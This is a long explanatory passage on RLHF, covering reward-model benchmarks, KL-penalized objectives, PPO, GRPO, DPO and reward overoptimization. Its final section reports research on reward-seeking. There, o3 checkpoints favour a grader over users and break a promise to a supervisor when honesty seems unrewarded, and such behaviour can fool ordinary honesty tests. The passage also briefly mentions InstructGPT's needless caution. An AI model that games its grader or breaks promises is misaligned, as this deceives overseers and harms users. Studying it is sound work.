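The ties category includes requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without large gaps between right answers such as "red" and "green". If one right answer scored much higher than the others, reinforcement learning would teach the policy to give that color every time.

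Skywork's 84.1 was still the highest score among the existing systems that *Skill-RM* (June 2026) compared. Two reasoning reward models with 32 billion parameters scored 71.0 and 70.1. Reasoning did better in Lee and colleagues' experiment when the data was the same. Skywork's lead over much larger reasoning models therefore suggests that better training data can matter more than the design.

Newer benchmarks cover what RewardBench 2 leaves out. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to answers that mix text and images. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can adapt to different preferences, using answers that are equally correct but differ in style. The best of 24 models chose correctly between two answers 69.97% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 49.27% when it had to pick the best from a larger group. A reward model can therefore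 be good at recognizing errors but poor at recognizing what a particular user wants.

### Why a more accurate reward model can teach more slowly

RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model will perform in some uses much better than in others. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each question in several public tests, then used each of 113 reward models to pick the best answer to each question. The reward models' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

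The link was much weaker when Malik and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning with 17 of the reward models. Very poor reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some top-scoring reward models barely improved the policy because they had started from a different language model than the policy. Performance also fell when the reward model and the policy had trained on different prompts. They recommend using a high-scoring reward model's training recipe on one's own model instead of downloading the reward model itself. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had earlier found that among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF.

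Razin and colleagues explain part of this difference. Picking the best of 16 answers depends only on their order, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for this. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose a second reward model scores A, B and C at 0.10, 0.05 and 0, and has large gaps only for answers that the policy almost never writes. It ranks the three answers perfectly, but the policy learns little because it gets almost the same reward for each.

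Reward variance again matters, here across the answers the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that the time to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. The second reward model's gaps are one-twentieth as large, so its variance is 1/400 as large. If every prompt were like this one, the minimum training time would be about seven times as long.

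They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, after putting all the scores on the same overall scale. One reward model ranked every pair correctly but was designed to leave only small gaps between the scores, and it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement. The correlation for accuracy on UltraFeedback answers was −0.51, partly because the experiment included the model with deliberately small gaps. A measure that combined variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

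The advantage of an inaccurate reward model with large gaps may not last. With long enough training, the true quality of the answers stopped improving sooner and sometimes fell, because the policy had begun to exploit the reward model's errors. In another experiment, the least accurate of four public reward models had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest increase in its own scores, but not in the true reward. The best reward model also depended on the policy, so a developer should test the candidates on answers from the policy they plan to train, and check both the ranking and the gaps.

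## Training the model against the reward

The reward model scores the three answers about Australia's capital 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the policy at first writes A (right and concise) with probability 0.2, B (right but rambling) with probability 0.3, and C (confidently wrong) with probability 0.5. Its average score is then 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.7. Reinforcement learning shifts probability from C to A and B.

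### The objective

If the policy maximized the score alone, it would give answer A every time. That would be fine here because the scores are sensible. Across thousands of prompts, however, the policy would also settle on answers that the reward model overrates. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

objective = average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The average covers the training prompts and the answers that the policy π writes to them. For one prompt, the KL divergence adds up this quantity over all possible answers:

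KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(*y* | *x*) × ln(π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*))

It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Suppose β is 1. An unchanged policy has an average reward of 0.7 and no penalty, so its objective is 0.7. A policy that always gives A has a reward of 2, but its KL divergence is ln(1 / 0.2) = 1.61, so its objective is 2 − 1.61 = 0.39. The best policy is between the two.

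### The ideal solution

Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, derives the best policy in a few steps. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, so both parts of the objective fit inside one average:

objective = average of [*r*(*x*, *y*) − β ln(π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*))]

Since *r* equals β ln(e^(*r*/β)), the two terms combine into a single logarithm:

objective = −β × average of ln[π(*y* | *x*) / (π_ref(*y* | *x*) × e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β))]

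The denominator is the reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products do not add up to 1, so we divide each by their sum, *Z*(*x*), to get a proper set of probabilities:

*q*(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) × e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

For each prompt, the objective is then

objective = β ln *Z*(*x*) − β × KL(π, *q*)

The policy does not affect the first term. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals *q*, so *q* is the ideal policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a belief update in which the reference model is the starting belief and e^(*r*/β) is the evidence.

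With β = 1, the factors for A, B and C are e² = 7.39, e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 1.48, 0.82 and 0.50, which add up to 2.79. Dividing by that sum gives probabilities of 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18.

| Policy | A | B | C | Right answers | Average score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.70 | 0 |
| Ideal, β = 5 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 57% | 0.83 | 0.01 |
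| Ideal, β = 1 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 82% | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Ideal, β = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 96% | 1.76 | 0.92 |

Halving β has the same effect on the ideal policy as doubling every score. The right value of β therefore depends on the scale of the rewards, and a developer who changes the reward model should choose β again. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the ideal policy, because the constant cancels when we divide by *Z*(*x*).

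At the ideal policy, the reward minus the penalty is the same for every answer. With β = 1, A has a reward of 2 and a penalty of ln(0.53 / 0.2) = 0.97, which leaves 1.03. C has a reward of 0, but it is rarer than in the reference model, so its penalty is −1.03, which also leaves 1.03. Moving more probability from C to A would gain nothing. The penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model, but it also preserves some of the reference model's mistakes.

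### Answers the reference model never gives

The formula multiplies each reference probability, so an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however high its reward. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that, for tasks with right and wrong answers, if the reference model never succeeds on a prompt, the best policy under the KL penalty is the reference model itself.

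Language models give almost every string of tokens some tiny probability, but in practice very rare answers are hard to learn. Suppose an excellent fourth answer had a reference probability of one in a billion. With β = 1, it would need a score of about 21 to become as likely as A. The policy would also have to generate it at least once during training before the reward model could score it.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that agents learn a new action only after it has succeeded in enough groups of attempts. The required number could be calculated before training and held across different learning rates, algorithms and model sizes. In a theoretical analysis, *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) finds that training may need exponentially many steps to learn answers that the starting model produces hardly more often than random guessing would. In its experiments,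 rewarding individual steps made some of these answers more likely, while rewarding only the final result did not.

A good answer can also become rarer during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a case in which the best answer starts with a probability of 1/6, the second-best with 1/3, and worthless answers share the rest. If the rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0, for example, the average is 0.47. In the simplest form of training, the push on each answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. That gives 0.09 for the best answer and 0.14 for the second-best. The second-best answer extends its lead because the policy writes it more often, and the paper proves that the best one can become extremely rare along the way.

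### One training step

For three answers, *Z*(*x*) is a short sum. A real prompt has far too many possible answers to list, so nobody can calculate the ideal policy directly. Reinforcement learning approaches it by repeating these steps:

1. The training program takes a batch of prompts.
2. The current policy writes one or more answers to each prompt.
3. The reward model scores the finished answers, and the reference model calculates how likely it would have been to write them.
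4. The program calculates each answer's *advantage*, which is how much better it did than expected.
5. The program changes the policy's parameters to make answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

In its basic form, the last step is

change in parameters = learning rate × advantage × ∇ ln π(*y* | *x*)

The gradient, ∇ ln π(*y* | *x*), is the direction of parameter change that raises the log-probability of the answer fastest. When the advantage is negative, the update moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

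Subtracting the expected reward makes learning less noisy. If answers A, B and C scored 102, 101 and 100, training on the raw scores would strongly reinforce any answer the policy wrote, including C. A's slightly larger push would prevail only after many samples. Subtracting the expected reward of 100.7 makes C's advantage negative immediately. This does not change the average direction of the update, because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1 and the effects of the subtracted constant cancel out.

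The program uses the probabilities from step 3 to compute the KL penalty. It takes the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, multiplies it by β, and typically subtracts the result from the reward. Averaged over many sampled answers, the subtracted amount equals the penalty in the objective.

### PPO

OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for InstructGPT. PPO can use the same batch of answers for several updates, which saves time because generating answers is slow. After the first update, the answers come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects for this using the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that generated it.

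Large ratios can cause destructive updates, so PPO limits the benefit of changing a token's probability. If *A* is the token's advantage, PPO maximizes

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the policy generated "Canberra" with probability 0.5. PPO stops raising that probability once it passes 0.6 if the advantage is positive, and stops lowering it once it falls below 0.4 if the advantage is negative. If another update has moved the probability in the wrong direction, PPO still applies the full correction.

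Clipping limits how much the model changes in each round of updates, while the KL penalty limits its total distance from the reference model. According to Lambert, developers often make just one update per batch, in which case every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The Tülu 3 project made four updates per batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, but only one for its 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable.

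PPO also trains a *value model*, which predicts the final reward from the text so far. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the change in that prediction when the token is added. Suppose the value model predicts 0.7 before answer C begins, 0.8 after "The capital of Australia is", and 0 after "Sydney". The word "Sydney" then has an advantage of −0.8, and the words before it have a total advantage of 0.1. Most PPO systems use generalized advantage estimation, which blends predictions over several steps to balance noise against errors in the value model.

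The value model is usually another full-sized language model that changes throughout training. PPO therefore needs four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. If the value model's predictions are poor, PPO rewards and penalizes the wrong tokens.

### REINFORCE and GRPO

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, uses the basic update without a value model. Its baseline can be as simple as the average reward in the batch. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several answers to each prompt and compares each one with the average of the others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, compares each answer with the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

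advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy answers the question about Australia four times and writes A, B, C and C. The average score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.83.

| Answer | Score | Score minus average | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.25 | 1.51 | 1.67 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| C | 0 | −0.75 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
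| C | 0 | −0.75 | −0.90 | −1.00 |

Both methods reinforce A strongly and B slightly, and make C less likely. Each RLOO advantage is exactly 4/3 of the difference between the answer's score and the average, so the two methods would differ only in scale if the other method didn't divide by the standard deviation. Both give one advantage to the whole answer. In C, the words "The capital of Australia is" receive the same −0.90 as "Sydney", and the model can learn that those words were not the problem only from many more samples.

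Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify meaningless differences between scores. If the four scores were 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99, the first and last answers would have advantages of 1.41 and −1.41. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division, but this also gives less weight to hard problems that the policy rarely solves, which can be the most useful ones.

GRPO usually adds the KL penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Lambert reports that many developers turn the penalty off when they train reasoning models with verifiable rewards. Turning it off is riskier with a learned reward model, because the policy can exploit the reward model's errors.

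GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, which can prevent the model from learning from rare but important tokens. Two newer variants, GSPO and CISPO, change this. GSPO uses one probability ratio for the whole answer, while CISPO caps each token's weight but never drops a token completely.

Large systems generate answers and update the policy on separate processors. The copy of the policy that writes the answers may be out of date, and even with identical parameters, the generation and training programs can calculate slightly different probabilities. Developers correct for this mismatch by reweighting each token, often with a cap on the weight. Lambert reports that many frontier laboratories also quietly use score centering, a 2026 method that removes a remaining bias.

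### Direct preference optimization

DPO starts from the same ideal policy but avoids both the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. Taking the logarithm of the formula for *q* and rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β ln(*q*(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)) + β ln *Z*(*x*)

We cannot calculate *Z*(*x*), but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two scores, so *Z*(*x*) cancels. Replacing *q* with the policy in training gives the DPO loss for one preference pair:

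loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

We can check this with the ideal policy for β = 1. The log-ratio is ln(0.53 / 0.2) = 0.97 for A and about −1.03 for C. The gap is 2, the same as the gap between the reward scores of A and C.

Training begins with π equal to π_ref, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. As in reward-model training, pairs ranked wrongly have the strongest effect. The developer can calculate the reference probabilities in advance, which Lambert says cuts peak memory use by about half.

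The loss depends only on the gap, so it can improve even while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose DPO trains on a pair in which the labeler chose A over C. If A's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and C's falls from 0.50 to 0.05, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.18. B would receive the remaining 0.85, but in a real model some of it could go to an answer that no labeler saw, such as "Melbourne". Developers should therefore track the probability of the chosen answers as well as the gap.

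Standard DPO never samples from the policy, so it cannot detect such an answer. Swamy and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, showed the benefit of fresh samples. In *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) describe an online version that samples two new answers each round, has a judge compare them and adds the result to the data. They also describe a term that accounts for uncertainty about the reward. This term pulls the policy towards a chosen set of safe answers when the data is fixed, and pushes it away from them to encourage exploration when the data is fresh.

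### Best-of-N and weighted imitation

Best-of-N sampling, which Kirk and colleagues used with 16 answers, returns the highest-scoring of *N* samples and leaves the policy unchanged.

In our example, with four samples from the reference model, the program returns C only if all four are C, which has probability 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06. It returns A if at least one sample is A, which has probability 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59. It returns B with the remaining probability of 0.35. The average score is 1.53 at a KL divergence of 0.56. The ideal policy with the same KL divergence would average about 1.55, so best-of-4 is almost as good here.

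Best-of-N is simple to set up and cannot damage the policy, but the model must write *N* answers to every request. It also works only if at least one of those answers is good. Developers can avoid the extra sampling by fine-tuning the policy to imitate the winning answers.

A related method imitates every sample but gives better ones more weight. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, proves that fine-tuning on samples from the reference model, each weighted by e^(*r*/β), has the same ideal policy as reinforcement learning. With β = 1, one example of A would count 7.39 times as much as one of C. In experiments on Qwen3 models with equal training budgets, weighted fine-tuning performed about as well as standard methods, though the methods' behavior differed more when good answers were rare among the samples.

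### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods for a developer who already has preference data.

| Method | Cost | Stability | Fresh samples | Typical use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | No policy training, but *N* answers per request | Very stable | At every request | Testing reward models and selecting examples for SFT |
| DPO | Low, with no reward model | Stable, but chosen answers can become less likely | Not required | Simple recipes, often between SFT and reinforcement learning |
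| REINFORCE and RLOO | Moderate, with no value model | Noisier with few samples per prompt | Yes | Simpler RLHF systems |
| PPO | Highest, with a value model to train | Sensitive to settings and value-model errors | Yes | Established RLHF systems |
| GRPO and its variants | Many answers per prompt, but no value model | Depends on differences within each group | Yes | Reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning |

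Manning, the publisher of Lambert's textbook, says PPO's usual way of estimating advantages is less central now that GRPO and RLOO are available. DPO remains useful, and the recipes for Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 all included a form of it. Lambert thinks DPO produces a good model but not the best one, and that most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods with higher peak performance.

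A small team could reasonably start with DPO, then test whether best-of-N sampling with a reward model improves the answers. If it does, the reward model contains information that the policy has not yet learned, which makes reinforcement learning more promising. If not, switching from DPO to PPO is unlikely to help. Lambert considers the choice of algorithm less important than the starting model and the data.

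### How learning spreads between prompts

The ideal solution treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. An update on one prompt therefore changes its answers to others. Suppose the program reinforces answer *y* to prompt *x*. For a small update, the effect on answer *y*′ to another prompt *x*′ is approximately

change in ln π(*y*′ | *x*′) ≈ learning rate × advantage × (*g* · *g*′)

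Here *g* and *g*′ are the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. Their dot product is positive when the same parameter changes make both answers more likely. Reinforcing "Canberra" over "Sydney" might make the model more likely to choose "Ankara" over "Istanbul" as the capital of Turkey, if it uses some of the same parameters to distinguish a capital from a country's largest city.

This is why RLHF can improve answers to prompts unlike those in the training set, such as InstructGPT's prompts in languages other than English. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) describes a clear example. A model never solved a difficult graph-search problem, so every reward was zero and it learned nothing. Denser rewards, incentives for variety and better ways of assigning credit did not help. When the researchers added easier versions of the problem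 to the training set, the model eventually solved the hard one with the same training algorithm.

Errors spread in the same way. Rewarding the one-word answer "Canberra" might also shorten an answer about a drug dose, even when that answer needs a warning. InstructGPT's needless caution about the cannonball and the pumpkin was probably an error of this kind. When more prompts share a flaw in their rewards, their updates push the policy more consistently toward the behavior that the flaw favors.

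The KL penalty offers little protection for kinds of input missing from the training prompts, because it is computed only on responses to those prompts. If they include no legal questions, the policy's legal answers can change substantially without any penalty. Developers should therefore measure KL divergence and answer quality on a separate set of prompts that covers every category they care about. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates can also limit unwanted changes.

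### Signs of trouble

A rising reward is only weak evidence that answers are improving. The next section covers how long to keep training, but some problems appear in the training records much earlier.

If rewards and answer lengths rise together, the reward model may favor long answers. To check, the developer can compare rewards among answers of similar length and read some of the longest. The way the program averages the loss may also make answers longer. Many GRPO systems average over the tokens in each answer, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. This can make long mistakes harder to unlearn. Giving every token equal weight, or dividing by a fixed length, removes the difference.

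If the policy often reaches the cap on answer length, the reward model has to score unfinished answers, which were rare in its training data, and its scores become unpredictable. Lambert recommends scoring only finished answers and giving unfinished ones a fixed penalty.

A sudden jump in KL divergence means the policy has changed more than intended in a few updates. The developer should stop training, return to an earlier checkpoint and compare answers from before and after the jump. The learning rate may be too high, or the samples may be too old. Lambert warns that the hardest bugs are silent implementation mistakes, such as applying a mask to the wrong tokens. An easy test is to check the KL divergence and the PPO ratios before the first update. The policy and the reference model are identical at that point, so the KL divergence should be zero and every ratio should be 1, apart from small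 numerical differences.

Entropy measures how varied the policy's answers are. In our example it is 1.03 nats for the reference model, 1.00 for the ideal policy with β = 1, and 0.59 for the ideal policy with β = 0.5. The share of right answers rises from 50% with the reference model to 82% with the β = 1 policy, so answers can improve with almost no loss of variety. If entropy falls close to zero, the policy writes nearly the same answer every time and has almost no chance of finding a better one. A larger β, a lower learning rate or a higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, may help prevent this, but too high a temperature produces malformed answers.

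The last sign is a growing share of groups whose answers all have the same score, which gives GRPO and RLOO no learning signal from those groups. The prompts may need filtering for difficulty again, the sampled answers may be too similar, or the reward model may be unable to tell better answers from worse ones. Near-ties also need attention, because GRPO can turn a score difference of 0.01 into a large advantage. The developer should read several groups before changing any settings. If the answers differ in quality, the reward model needs improvement, and if they are almost identical, the policy has stopped exploring.

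## Knowing how far to train

A reward model approximates human judgment, and it becomes less reliable as reinforcement learning moves the policy's answers away from those that people compared. At first, the answers improve as their scores rise, but past some point the scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. This is *overoptimization*, a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

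### How scores and quality come apart

Suppose the policy can also write answer D, which names Melbourne as the capital of Australia and cites invented government documents. The reference model writes D only once in a thousand attempts, so labelers never compared it with anything. The reward model has learned to favor citations and gives D a score of 6. People who checked the documents would find D worse than C, so we set its true quality at −1. The reward model's scores for A, B and C (2, 1 and 0) match their true quality.

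The table applies the formula for the ideal policy to all four answers. C's reference probability falls to 0.499 to make room for D.

| Policy | Share of D | Average score | True quality | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Ideal, β = 5 | 0.3% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Ideal, β = 1 | 12.6% | 1.94 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Ideal, β = 0.5 | 92.3% | 5.67 | −0.79 | 6.17 |

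Reducing β from 1 to 0.5 nearly triples the score but makes the answers much worse than before training. Without D, the same change raises the share of right answers from 82% to 96%. The safe amount of training therefore depends on overrated answers that the developer may never have seen.

Collecting more comparisons of the SFT model's answers may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers a reward model that cannot represent human preferences perfectly. Even with unlimited comparisons, it would learn the best fit to human preferences on the SFT model's answers, which is generally not the best fit for the answers the policy writes later.

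### The gold-model experiment

Measuring overoptimization with people is expensive because they have to judge answers from many stages of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called this the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each small model and recorded the gold score along the way.

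The gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described its path using *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-N: gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* × *d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* × ln *d*)

The starting policy's gold score is set at 0. The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods, and *b* is unrelated to the penalty weight β. Roughly, *a* sets how fast quality rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it.

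For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence has a simple formula. Imagine ranking every answer the model could write from worst to best, with positions from 0 to 1. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere, while the best of *N* samples lands at position *u* with density *N* × *u*^(*N*−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL = ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*

This is about 1.84 nats for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. The formula assumes that no two answers tie. Ties are common in the original example about Australia, so with four samples the formula gives 0.64 nats, slightly above the exact 0.56. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N curve using data up to *N* = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

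The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1). If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.4, values chosen only for illustration, the peak is at *d* = 4.48, or about 20 nats, with a gold score of 1.79. By 100 nats the score has dropped to 0.79, and at about 148 nats the policy is no better than when it started. If *b* is 0.5 instead, the peak comes at 7.4 nats and reaches only 1.36. A modest change in the reward model can therefore move the best stopping point a long way.

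In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller *b*, while *a* hardly changed under reinforcement learning, so the policy could be trained further and was better at its peak. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times did not raise it. A larger policy gained less from training and peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though the experiments covered only two policy sizes.

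Gao and colleagues distinguish two main reasons why scores overstate quality. If the score is true quality plus random noise, selecting high scores favors answers whose scores the noise happened to raise. When quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average. This slows improvement but can't make quality fall as scores rise. They attribute that fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training data, where a feature such as length may no longer indicate quality.

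The gold model's labels were perfectly consistent, and the experiment left out cases where people choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Real training could therefore go wrong sooner. Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length did not reduce overoptimization in that study and may have made it worse.

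### Stopping in time

The most direct remedy is to save the policy at regular intervals, ask people to compare each version's answers with the reference model's, and stop when the win rate levels off. The judges must compare new answers, because the reward model was trained on their old comparisons. Shen and colleagues' run at ByteDance peaked and then declined, which shows that training for too long can undo earlier gains.

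Most of the cost is for labels. If a checkpoint's true win rate is 60%, the rate measured from 400 comparisons will usually be within about 5 percentage points of it. Testing five checkpoints this way would take 2,000 comparisons, or $2,000 to $20,000 at the $1 to $10 each that Lambert reports. With 400 comparisons per checkpoint, the developer can detect a large decline but not a difference of one or two points between neighboring checkpoints. Picking the highest of several noisy results also overstates how good the chosen policy is, so the developer should measure it again with new comparisons.

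A second reward model, trained on separate comparisons and never used as the reward, can score every checkpoint with little effort. A widening gap between the two models' scores is a reason to call in human judges earlier. But the second model will miss any error it shares with the first.

With broad inputs, there may be no single best stopping point. Answers about travel could still be improving after answers about drug doses have started getting worse, and questions about drug doses might be too rare for this to show in the average. The developer should have people judge each important category separately, even though this multiplies the labeling cost. If one category gets worse early, the developer can remove its prompts from later training but still needs to check its answers, because updates on other prompts can change them.

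A KL budget takes much less work, because the training program already computes the KL divergence and can stop at a chosen limit. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, changing the strength of the KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. The policy reached the same gold score at any given KL divergence, and a stronger penalty only made the score level off sooner. They warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

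A KL budget found for one method also can't be assumed to suit another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement. Harmless rewording can increase the KL divergence, while a small change to the wording of a drug dose can matter a great deal and increase it very little.

### Making the reward harder to exploit

Developers can also try to repair the reward model so that the policy can train for longer. Ensembles, described earlier, are one option, but they require training and running several reward models.

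Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, instead train one reward model to give low scores to answers that the comparisons do not support. After ordinary training, a program samples several answers to each prompt and picks the one with the highest score. The reward model then updates to reduce

average score of the picked answers − average score of reference answers + *w* × loss on the human comparisons

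The first two terms push down the scores of answers that look best. The last term, with weight *w*, counteracts this when people actually preferred those answers. In our example, comparisons with B and C would keep A's score high, but nothing would do the same for D. But the program has to find D first, and a set of 16 samples from the reference model would include it only about 1.6% of the time.

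On Reddit summaries, best-of-N sampling with this pessimistic reward model beat the human-written summary 39.2% of the time, compared with 32.0% for the ordinary reward model. PPO with no KL penalty also produced a good policy at a high KL divergence, and a strict KL budget would have ruled out that policy. The method adds another round of training and sampling, and the developer has to choose *w* carefully. Too much pessimism lowers the scores of good but unusual answers, which could be a serious drawback for an assistant that handles many kinds of request.

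Off-policy correction reuses the old comparisons but gives more weight to those that resemble the current policy's answers. Ackermann and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by

weight = (π(chosen) × π(rejected)) / (π_SFT(chosen) × π_SFT(rejected))

For the original three answers, the ideal policy with β = 1 gives probabilities of 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18. The comparison between A and B now counts about 2.6 times as much as before, and the one between B and C only 0.35 times as much. Less of the reward model's capacity therefore goes to a mistake that the policy has mostly stopped making.

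This method needs no new labels or samples, and it did better than standard PPO and DPO on Reddit summaries and on AlpacaFarm's chatbot task. But the developer has to retrain the reward model several times during the run. The weights can also become extreme. If the policy is 1% more likely than the SFT model to choose each token of a 300-token answer, the ratio for that answer is about 20. A few pairs may then dominate training, so Ackermann and colleagues describe ways to flatten the weights, though this makes the correction less exact. Weighting also can't add a judgment about an answer like D when the data contains none.

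Only new comparisons can do that, and Razin and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, showed their value. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of *k* rounds by assuming that each covers an equal share of *d* and that each new reward model starts with the same *a* and *b*. Under these assumptions, the final gold score rises by *b* × *d* × ln *k*. In our illustration, at *d* = 4.48, two rounds would raise the score from 1.79 to 3.04, and four would raise it to 4.28. Each doubling of the rounds adds the same amount to the score but requires twice as many new reward models.

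The team did not test this formula and expects it to fail when the rounds become too short. Collecting new comparisons is also the most expensive remedy because every round requires more human labels, and training may have to wait for them. Even so, makers of deployed assistants repeat such rounds.

### Learning what the grader wants

The policy in these examples exploits the reward model's errors without any notion of a reward model. A more capable model might work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. In one of its examples, a user asks a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicates that the grader rewards even numbers. The model reasons about the grader and returns 4.

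Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards the right behavior, because seeking reward and trying to help the user then lead to the same behavior. The model's written reasoning is an incomplete guide to its motives, and a capable model may recognize a test that openly mentions a grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model had learned about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If both copies followed the grader's preference, their coding styles would differ, and the researchers used that difference to measure reward-seeking.

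The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies this test to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Their choices between those three changed much less, so the checkpoints weren't becoming generally more obedient to whatever the documents described.

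The team also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish a coding task. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
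| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when honesty appeared to earn reward, but far less honest when it did not. An ordinary honesty test could therefore mislead if the model detected what the test was grading, so a good score on a familiar test is weak evidence that further training is safe.

The method identified most of the preferences that the researchers had deliberately trained into other models. The rise in reward-seeking was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on some longer ones. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of input they tested.

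vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. The model, the training and the test materials all differed from the o3 study, so the result doesn't overturn it, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking.

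### What varied training favors

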